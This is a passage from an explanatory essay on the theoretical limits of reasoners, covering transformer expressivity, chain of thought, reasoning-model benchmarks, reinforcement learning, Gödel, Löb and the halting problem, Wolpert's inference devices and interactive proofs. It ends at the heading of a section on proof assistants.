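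In the 1980s David Barrington proved that any problem in a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰, can be rewritten as a problem about rearranging five objects. So if fixed-depth circuits could solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length, they could solve everything in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe they can't, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that we don't even know whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. The claim that transformers cannot track the cups therefore depends on an unproved conjecture.

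What a transformer can work out also depends on how precisely it stores its numbers. The proofs for TC⁰ let the number of digits grow slowly with the length of the input. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) fixed the number of digits, as real hardware does. They proved a stronger result, without relying on a conjecture, that such a transformer cannot solve even the light-switch problem for lists of every length.

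These theorems imply only that any particular network would fail on a long enough list, so they have little bearing on the lists people actually use. A network can combine two neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement before working out where any ball is. If it does this to every neighbouring pair at once, each round halves the list, and sixteen rounds are enough for 64,000 swaps. A transformer with a few layers for each round could therefore handle a list that long, if training found suitable weights.

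Recurrent networks do not have this limit. They read one token at a time and update a stored state, much as a person watching the cups would. Merrill and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network learned to combine rearrangements with a single layer, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. State-space models, which look recurrent but restrict how the state can change, also failed until a small change let the update depend on the input. Likewise, Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained small networks to give the exact chess position after a sequence of moves from real games, and recurrent models did much better than a transformer of similar size.

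### Writing out the steps

A transformer can also get past the limit by writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Given the list of swaps, it can write "C B A D E", then "C B E D A", and so on. At each step it only has to read the latest arrangement it wrote and apply the next swap, which is easy for a few layers.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can imitate any circuit of *T* gates by writing *T* steps. At each step, it looks up the two values that feed the next gate, computes the gate's output and writes it down. They also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. The transformers did this well when they wrote intermediate steps, but without them accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from one to five.

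Li and colleagues tested whether the steps helped only by giving the network more examples to learn from. They trained other transformers to predict the same partial results without letting them read back their own answers. These did better than the transformers trained on final answers alone, but only those that wrote and read back their steps solved the task well.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute. The table combines their results with a tighter bound for short chains that Kolaitis and Sengupta report, for an input of *n* tokens:

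| Steps the transformer writes | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* (some 20 steps for a million tokens) | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of states, such as the five cups, but nothing that takes much more than *n*² time |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

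The positive results in the last two rows assume slightly idealised transformers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, attention gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the others, the network can normalise selected parts of its internal vectors, and numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length. The results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A polynomial number of steps can also be very large, and Merrill and Sabharwal admit that running a big transformer that many times is probably impractical.

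A model can also reason in steps that aren't written as words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews designs that run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, which also adds successive stages of computation. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that a model that could carry out the steps internally would be more powerful than one that had to write them out.

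The limit applies to a transformer that has to answer at once. If the same network can write out intermediate steps before answering, its limits become roughly those of any computer with the same amount of time.

### The dispute over puzzles

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. In theory, this lets the models follow any simple procedure for as long as they have room to write. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

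Shojaee and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens for each answer and examined 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, neither kind solved any. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, though they were well below the token limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general methods for solving problems.

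Critics replied that some of the failures came from the tests. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move, too few to write the move down. In another puzzle, the models had to take pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross, so no model could have passed those tests.

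*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did very well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when asked to write a program that prints the moves rather than list the moves themselves. They did this in fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the models may have remembered a program, since textbooks often include one for this puzzle. But the result does show that a model can have a method for solving the puzzle even if it fails to write out the moves.

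The same critique argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but choosing each one is trivial, whereas someone solving a river-crossing puzzle has to consider several options. Models could make over a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and still fail at planning problems that need far fewer.

A low, constant error rate could also look like a collapse. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, it will complete five disks without a mistake 97% of the time and ten disks 36% of the time, but it will almost never complete 15, which takes 32,767 moves. Its ability to choose the next move is the same in all three cases. People would also make mistakes long before finishing 15 disks.

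The critics seem right about the largest puzzles, but their objections do not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river crossing puzzle with only three pairs and a boat for two, even though that version can be solved in eleven trips. The token limit also does not directly explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles became harder, though a model might stop early if it predicts that the full answer will not fit.

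Newer models still have trouble with long procedures. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test in which a model reads a list of changes to several variables and gives their final values. At the easiest of its four levels, a variable keeps its first value, and at the next, new values replace old ones. The third level adds an amount to a variable's current value, and the hardest swaps variables, as in the five-cup problem. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the two easiest levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance when the lists reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

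The models probably failed because they had not learned to do the task reliably. The theorems about TC⁰ do not explain these failures. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* proves that an idealised transformer can handle every problem at the third level without writing any steps, yet the models failed there too. A short program could track the variables exactly, so a model that wrote and ran one could avoid the difficulty.

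### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve.

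In a common test, a model gets *k* attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the model solves the problem 1% of the time with one attempt and 92% of the time with 256. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 60% improves the one-attempt rate by 59 percentage points, but the 256-attempt rate by only about 8.

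In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. For example, with 128 attempts at each problem in the Minerva benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the models more likely to give solutions they could already produce, but also made them try fewer approaches.

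But many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who made 1,024 random guesses, allowing repeats, would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning to be correct. By this measure, the trained models in their study kept their advantage on AIME problems even with many attempts.

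Shojaee and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary ones at the same total number of tokens. The two kinds did about equally well on an older set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME and led by even more on the 2025 one. This could mean that reasoning helps more on harder problems, or that the models had seen some of the older problems in training. People did better on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, so the newer problems may not be harder.

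Longer training seems to change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on the problems where the original model did worst.

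Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment with invented functions that rearrange or change strings of letters. They first taught a model what each function did, then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine functions in ways it had not practised, including in longer chains than it had trained on.

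The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because making existing steps more likely can let a language model solve problems that were practically impossible for it before. Strictly speaking, no solution is completely new to the model, which could print any text by luck. But suppose a solution requires 40 correct choices in a row, and the model makes each one with a probability of 10%. It will find the solution about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the probability of each choice to 90%, the model will succeed about once in 68 attempts.

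Training could not start with that problem, though, because the model would never solve it and so would never receive a reward. The model would first have to learn the steps from shorter problems. This fits a finding by Charlie Zhang and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve only when the training problems were difficult for it but still within its reach.

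### Physical bounds on any computer

Better training and designs can improve a reasoner only up to a limit, because computers are physical objects. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast any computer could be. Quantum mechanics implies that a system with energy *E* can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2*E*/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, which would make it resemble an explosion, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

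Lloyd later estimated that the observable universe could have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Checking every subset of 400 objects would take more operations than that, as would factoring a 600-digit number by trying every possible divisor.

These bounds apply to people and machines of every design, unless our physics is wrong. But they limit methods more directly than knowledge. To show that physics prevents any reasoner from working out an answer, we would also have to show that no faster method exists, and nobody has shown this for factoring.

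In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that for chess on an *n* × *n* board, with more pieces on larger boards, the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board, whatever the method. Their proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture. So for large enough boards, no physical computer could work out the winner from every position. Because the theorem is about how the time grows as boards get larger, it does not rule out a short, undiscovered proof of who wins ordinary chess.

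### Predicting chaotic systems

Some predictions fail even with a perfect theory and plenty of computing power. One example is predicting the result of repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary, each doubling removes the first digit after the point. If you measured the starting number to 20 binary digits, 20 doublings remove them all, and you know only that the result is between 0 and 1.

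In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially like this. The rate of growth is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If the initial error is ε and we can tolerate an error of δ, then predictions remain useful for about

*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives this formula with an extra constant, which we can take to be 1.

Suppose λ is 1 per day, so that errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 each day. If the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerance, predictions are useful for 6.9 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, so that the error is a millionth of the tolerance, only doubles this to 13.8 days. To predict 100 days ahead with a tolerance of one kilometre, we would need an initial error of about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ metres, far smaller than a proton.

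The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in measurement extends reliable forecasts by less time than the last.

This limit comes mainly from the information a reasoner has, so a more intelligent machine with the same instruments would face it too. A machine that forecasts the weather badly might still improve a great deal before reaching it. The limit applies to the system's exact states, so a forecaster who has no idea whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next July can still be confident that July will be warmer than January.

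## Truths that logic places beyond a given reasoner

Some truths are beyond a reasoner's reach for purely logical reasons, however good its instruments are and however fast it computes. These limits differ from those in weather forecasting, where better instruments would let a forecaster predict further ahead.

### A truth that nobody can know

Suppose the number of books on a certain desk is even, but nobody ever counts them or finds out in any other way. Then this sentence is true: "The number of books is even, and nobody ever knows that it is." Write *p* for "the number of books is even" and K*p* for "someone, at some time, knows that *p*". The sentence becomes "*p* and not K*p*", and a short argument shows that nobody could know it:

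1. Suppose someone knows that *p* and not K*p*.
2. Anyone who knows that two things are true knows each of them. So someone knows that *p*, which makes K*p* true.
3. By the same rule, someone knows that not K*p*. Whatever someone knows is true, so K*p* is false.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition is impossible.

Frederic Fitch published this argument in 1963, but he got it from an anonymous referee in 1945. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), no one discovered until 2005 that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church.

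The argument also works for a single reasoner. Suppose the number of books is even and a machine, M, never finds this out. Then M cannot know that "the number of books is even, and M never knows that it is". Someone else could know this by counting the books and observing M. So for every reasoner that isn't omniscient, there is at least one truth that it cannot know.

This is awkward for philosophers such as Michael Dummett, who held that every truth is knowable. If they are right, no sentence of the form "*p* and not K*p*" can be true, so every truth must be known by someone at some time, which is absurd. W. D. Hart and McGinn rediscovered the argument in 1976.

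One reply is to weaken the claim that every truth is knowable. Neil Tennant says only that a truth is knowable if supposing that someone knows it does not lead to a contradiction, which excludes Fitch's sentence. Critics complain that his only reason for this restriction is to avoid the paradox. Dummett himself restricted the claim to "basic" statements, but this also excludes many compound statements that people can easily know. Dorothy Edgington suggested that someone in a different possible situation could know that, in ours, the number is even and nobody knows it. But it is hard to see how that person could think about precisely our situation, since they would have no contact with it.

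Another reply is to change the logic. Intuitionistic logic does not allow us to infer a statement from the denial of its denial. Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that in this logic, Fitch's argument still shows that no truth is unknown, but we can't go on to conclude that every truth is known. But it still follows that if nobody ever knows that *p*, then *p* is false. Few people would believe, for example, that if nobody ever knows that there is a fragment of Roman pottery at a certain spot, there isn't one.

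Whichever reply is best, the example shows little about important truths. Anyone can find out whether the number of books on the desk is even by counting them. Counting makes Fitch's sentence false, so they can't come to know that sentence this way, but they still learn whether the number is even. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the argument shows at best a "structural unknowability" that comes from logic alone. The argument gives no reason to think that the origin of consciousness, for example, is unknowable.

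### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that no consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of arithmetic is complete. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a program can check whether any proposed proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language.

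To prove this, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with whole numbers, so a system F that can do arithmetic can also prove facts about its own proofs. He constructed an arithmetical sentence G for which F proves that

G is true if and only if F has no proof of G.

Suppose F had a proof of G. That proof could be checked within F, so F would also prove that G has a proof, and therefore that G is false. F would then be inconsistent. Now suppose F proved that G is false. F would then prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving that 0 doesn't, that 1 doesn't, and so on for every number. This is not quite a contradiction, because F doesn't combine the separate results into a proof that no number does, so Gödel had to assume that F never does this. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence that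 needs only the assumption that F is consistent.

If F is consistent, G is true, because F has no proof of it. G is unprovable only in F, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns that the common description of G as "true but unprovable" is misleading. Another system could take G as an axiom and prove it in one line. The theorem also does not apply to some useful theories, because they cannot express enough arithmetic. Alfred Tarski showed that a standard formal version of Euclidean geometry is complete, and that a program can decide any question in it.

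By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. F can carry out the first half of Gödel's argument, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

There is an odd way around this if we follow Rosser and count a proof of a statement only when no proof of the opposite statement has a smaller code number. F has a proof that 0 is not 1, and it can check that no proof with a smaller code number shows that 0 is 1. Any proof that 0 is 1 would therefore have a larger code number and would not count. F can prove this, which looks like a proof of its own consistency, but the definition only excludes the proofs we were worried about without showing that there are none.

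Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would offer little reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

### Moving the limit

Adding the missing axiom produces a stronger system with the same kind of limit. Let F₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and let F₁ be F₀ with the extra axiom "F₀ is consistent". F₁ proves F₀'s Gödel sentence, because F₀ already proves that the sentence follows from F₀'s consistency. But F₁ is also a formal system, so it has its own Gödel sentence and cannot prove its own consistency. The same is true of F₂, which adds "F₁ is consistent", and of every later system in the series.

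Adding the whole infinite series of axioms at once does not help. A program can still recognise which statements are in the series, so the result is another formal system with its own Gödel sentence. Much stronger axioms do not help either. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is enough for all ordinary mathematics and proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

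A machine that accepts only what it can prove from fixed axioms will always miss some truths of arithmetic. An engineer can add any particular missing truth as an axiom, but no list of axioms that a program could check will let the machine prove every truth of arithmetic.

### The halting problem

Alan Turing found a related limit on programs. Some programs stop and others run forever, and it would be useful to know in advance which a given program will do. Suppose a program H could always tell us. Given the text of any program and an input, H correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever". We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and does the following:

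1. It asks H what that program will do when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers "stops", D runs forever.
3. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own text as input, it runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever." H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Turing's result still allows many individual cases to be decided. Anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. A program that checks whether other programs stop could also be right whenever it gives a definite answer, if it sometimes answers "I don't know". In theory, even the general problem can be solved for machines with limited memory. A machine with 100 bits of memory and no further input has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But checking this could take about 10³⁰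 steps, and an ordinary laptop has billions of times as much memory.

The halting problem also shows that Gödel's limit does not depend on how a machine reaches its answers, so it applies even to language models, which do not derive everything they write from axioms. Suppose a program ran forever, printing sentences of arithmetic, and eventually printed every true sentence and never a false one. We could use it to solve the halting problem. The claim that a certain program stops can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, so we would only have to wait until either that sentence or its negation appeared. Since no program can solve the halting problem, any program that prints no false sentences must leave out some true ones.

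This limit applies to everything that computes. A program that learns from outside might print more truths than it could by itself, but if what it learns comes from another program, the two together form a larger program with the same limit. A program could print every truth if it also printed many falsehoods, but it would then be too unreliable to know much arithmetic, even under the thin definition of knowledge.

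That definition allows a machine to know things it cannot prove. A model might learn from a reliable textbook that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and it would then know this the way most people do.

### Löb's theorem and self-trust

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system can rarely prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. A system F with about as much arithmetic as Gödel's second theorem requires can prove "if F proves A, then A is true" only if it already proves A.

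We can derive this from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F proves that if F proves A, then A is true, but F does not prove A. Then adding "A is false" to F as a new axiom keeps it consistent. In the enlarged system, it follows from this axiom that F does not prove A. But F does not prove A exactly when the enlarged system is consistent. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

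A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a reasoner cannot usefully prove its own soundness, even one statement at a time, because F can prove "if F proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that it proves anyway. Taking A to be "0 = 1" gives Gödel's second theorem, which says that F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

For example, suppose two machines accept only what they can prove in F, and the first tells the second that it has proved A. Even if the second is certain that the first has proved A, it cannot in general conclude that A is true, because it cannot prove that F's theorems are true. If the first machine also sends the proof, the second can check each step and accept A. The limit therefore matters most when a machine has to rely on another's result without seeing the proof, as it might if it were designing a successor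 whose proofs it could not predict. An engineer can avoid this problem by giving the first machine a weaker system than the second, or by adding to the second machine's system the axiom that F is sound. With that axiom, the second machine would use a stronger system than F, but it could not prove that stronger system sound.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in several works from 1989 onwards. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, counts this criticism of mechanism, the view that minds work like machines, among the best-known philosophical applications of the theorems. The argument goes roughly as follows:

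1. Suppose that a person's mathematical reasoning is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. The person can see that F is consistent.
3. So the person can see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
4. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence.
5. So the person can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

If this argument worked, the limits in this section would apply to artificial reasoners but not to us. The problem is in the second step, because F itself proves that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The person's only advantage over F would therefore be knowing that F is consistent. We can often know this about a simple system such as Peano arithmetic. But a system that captured everything a person could ever prove would be enormously complicated, and nobody knows how to write it down. Even if someone showed us the right system, we might not recognise it as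 a description of ourselves, let alone know that it was consistent.

People are not reliable judges of consistency either. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic as a basis for arithmetic, and its axioms seemed obvious to him. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose would say that mathematicians correct such mistakes, and that he is concerned only with what they can establish beyond doubt. But Frege had little or no doubt about his axioms until he got the letter.

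The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated this with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, although everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody concludes from this that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind than other people.

Gödel concluded, more cautiously than Lucas, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems it can never solve. Lucas and Penrose need a reason to reject the second possibility. Their conclusion still has some influence on debates about consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) covers fourteen objections to conscious digital machines, including the view that consciousness requires an ability that no computation could provide, but Gödel's theorems do not show that people have such an ability.

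### Reasoners inside the world they describe

Every reasoner, human or machine, is part of the world it reasons about. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) showed that this alone prevents it from answering every question correctly. He noticed that observing, predicting and remembering have the same structure. Someone sets up a device to address a question, and the device later gives an answer. Both the setup and the answer are physical events, so they belong to the history of the universe that the question is about.

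Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version of the definition. In each possible history of the universe, an inference device has a setup and answers "yes" or "no". The device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, there is a setup such that, in every history containing it, the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

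Here is his smallest example, with weather in place of his abstract numbers:

| Possible history | Setup | Device's answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| *b* | 2 | no | cloudy |
| *c* | 1 | no | clear |

Setup 1 answers "Will it be cloudy?" It occurs in histories *a* and *c*, and its answer is right in both. Setup 2 answers "Will it be clear?" It occurs only in history *b*, where its answer, "no", is right. So this device can infer the state of the sky. The definition is generous, since the second answer might be right by accident, but even under this definition no device can infer everything.

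No matter how it is set up, a device that must answer "yes" or "no" cannot correctly say whether its own answer will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong, because its answer is not "no". If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because its answer is "no" and it should have said "yes". A device with a third option, such as staying silent, could avoid the mistake but would still leave the question unanswered.

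The proof does not rely on any laws of physics. It holds even in a finite, deterministic universe, and even for a device that can solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that a vast enough intellect could predict the whole future of a deterministic universe. We can phrase the question as one about the future. Suppose Laplace's intellect will answer at eleven o'clock, and that a trace showing which answer it gave will last until noon. We ask it whether the universe at noon will lack the trace of a "yes". Either answer would be wrong, because a "yes" would leave that trace and a "no" would not.

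A second device might answer the question that defeats the first. So Laplace could build a team of such intellects, with a supervisor to choose which one should answer each question. But the whole team would be one larger device, and a question about the team's own answer would defeat it.

Wolpert's second theorem is about pairs of devices in which the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice's answer will be "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob's answer will not be "yes". If Bob says "yes" and is right, Alice also says "yes", which is wrong because Bob did say "yes". If Bob says "no" and is right, Alice also says "no", which is wrong because Bob did not say "yes". So at least one must be mistaken. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the others.

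These theorems rule out little ordinary knowledge. The device in the table can still infer the state of the sky, and a machine can read its earlier answers from its memory and report them accurately. A question that a device cannot answer correctly always depends on the answer it is about to give. Wolpert also shows that an account of knowledge based on inference devices avoids the problem of logical omniscience, because an agent can know the product of two primes without being able to answer questions about the factors.

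### An observer that cannot see everything

In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change by chance or according to strict laws.

Suppose a machine with a ten-bit memory for recording what it sees is in a room with a lamp that is either on or off. The memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, but the room, which includes both the memory and the lamp, has 2,048. Some different states of the room must therefore correspond to the same memory state, so the machine cannot tell them apart. Adding another bit of memory would not help, because it would also double the number of room states. The machine could do better if the lamp always matched one of its bits, since fewer combinations would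 then be possible.

A second observer outside the room, with a bigger memory, could distinguish all 2,048 states, but not all the states of a larger system that included itself. So no machine could hold a complete and exact picture of the present universe. But it might know the universe's laws, because a law can be far shorter than a description of everything that obeys it. It could also know a great deal about itself, although experiments are needed to find out how well language models do this.

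### Why these limits are not cognitive closure

A machine subject to Gödel's theorem can write down its Gödel sentence and prove that the sentence is true if its axioms are consistent. An inference device may likewise understand why it can't answer the question about its own answer. In McGinn's terms, these reasoners are not closed to the truths in question, because they have the concepts they need, whereas a monkey lacks the concept of an electron. Fitch's sentence about the books also contains no difficult concepts.

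We also have proofs of these limits, whereas the argument for closure depends on an analogy with animals or on doubtful claims about how people form concepts. We can prove the limits because each is relative to a particular reasoner. Another system can prove F's Gödel sentence, and another device can predict the first one's answer. None of the theorems identifies a truth about consciousness, or anything else in nature, that every reasoner must miss.

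Tarski's theorem on truth comes closest to closure. By this theorem, no formula in the language of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of that language's true sentences. If one were, we could use Gödel's method to construct a sentence that was true if and only if it was not true. So a reasoner whose only concepts were those definable in the language of arithmetic would lack the concept of arithmetical truth. But this limit too depends on the language. In set theory we can easily define truth for arithmetic, though not for set theory as a whole.

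### Recent claims about AI

Some recent preprints claim that theorems of this kind restrict AI much more severely. Bulin (2025), in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability*, argues that parts of an undecidable system inherit its undecidability, so new computer architectures cannot escape the limit and models of complex systems run up against it too. Bulin's theorem concerns a system A whose output no program can compute in general, and a part B such that

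*f*_A(*x*) = *z*(*f*_B(*x*), *ψ*(*x*)),

where programs can compute *z* and *ψ*. It follows that no program can compute B's output either. If one could, we would only have to apply *z* to get A's output.

The proof is correct, but the equation assumes that B already performs all the difficult computation. Most parts of a system do not do this. No program can predict in general whether a universal computer will halt, yet the computer may consist entirely of easily predicted gates, such as ones that output 1 when both their inputs are 1. The theorem also concerns exact answers for every input, so scientists may still be able to approximate a complex system usefully by modelling its parts.

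In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) argues that no finite system of rules can originate the theorem that it has limits, although it could understand the theorem if someone told it. He counts neural networks as systems of this kind, so he thinks an AI that says it has limitations must be repeating something that came from outside.

Buono reasons that such a system rewrites one expression at a time. For example, it might have one rule that replaces 0 + *x* with *x* and another for adding one. Neither rule applies to *a* + *b* if *a* and *b* are unfamiliar symbols. He says the system can never report that no rule applies, because each step applies a single rule and none examines the whole set.

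But what one step can do is a poor guide to what a long series of steps can do. A computer processor also carries out one small instruction at a time, yet it can run a program that reads a list of rules and reports that none of them applies to *a* + *b*. The list can even include the program's own rules, because a theorem proved by Stephen Kleene, which Buono himself uses, lets us write programs with access to their own text.

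Buono also wrongly says that a program can decide whether a statement is derivable because it can list all the derivations. Such a program will eventually find any derivable statement, but it may search forever for one that isn't derivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difference between listing a set and deciding what belongs to it as the essence of the first incompleteness theorem. If derivability were decidable, no consistent system could be strong enough for Buono's argument.

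The plainest objection comes from his own definition, under which a system autonomously generates any statement that can be derived in it. F can derive "if F is consistent, then F does not prove G", which is a theorem about F's own limits. A program that printed every derivation in F, in order of length, would eventually print a derivation of this theorem without any help. F cannot prove the unconditional statement "F does not prove G", but Gödel had already shown that in 1931.

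Proof assistants, which are programs that verify every step of a formal proof, have checked Gödel's theorems. Natarajan Shankar used one to check the first theorem in 1986, and Lawrence Paulson used one to check both in 2013. These cases show that ordinary rules of inference are enough to derive the results. They do not show that a machine can think of the theorems for itself, since people planned the proofs, and Buono accepts that a machine could verify what people tell it.

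A fairer test of originality would be to train a model only on mathematics written before 1931 and see whether it discovered incompleteness. It might well fail, but since a machine can follow each step of the proof, failure would show only that the model had not found it.

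## Whether a reasoner can tell which of its answers are right

Proofs, like many other answers, are usually much easier to check than to find. To check a claim that 40 specific objects out of 100 together weigh exactly one tonne, you only have to add their 40 weights, but finding those 40 yourself might take an enormous search. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that computers cannot solve all of these problems in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

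"No" answers are harder to check. If no selection of the objects weighs exactly a tonne, nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would always prove it. A weak reasoner can still sometimes check a "no" by questioning a stronger reasoner.

### Questioning a stronger reasoner

A graph, in this context, is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same shape if we can rename the dots of one to get the other. To prove that two graphs have the same shape, it is enough to show the renaming. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a weak computer, the verifier, to check a stronger computer's claim that two graphs have different shapes. In each round:

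1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. It shuffles the names of that graph's dots at random and sends the result to the stronger computer, the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

Suppose that in the first graph one dot is joined to three others, and in the second four dots are joined in a row. Only the first graph has a dot with three lines, no matter how the verifier shuffles the names, so the prover can always answer correctly. With thousands of dots, the difference might be too subtle for the verifier to find, but a powerful enough prover could find it.

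Now suppose the claim is false and the graphs have the same shape. Randomly shuffling either graph then produces any given result with the same probability, so the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin. The prover can only guess, and it will be right half the time. A false claim therefore survives *k* rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

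The verifier never learns how the graphs differ. It also cannot convince anyone else by showing them a record of the conversation, because it knew the result of every coin toss and could have written the prover's answers itself.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a conversation between a prover and a verifier can settle any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it would take far longer than the verifier has. So a reasoner can sometimes verify answers that it could never have worked out. But the question has to be mathematically exact, and the prover must not be able to predict the verifier's random choices.

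### What a proof assistant checks

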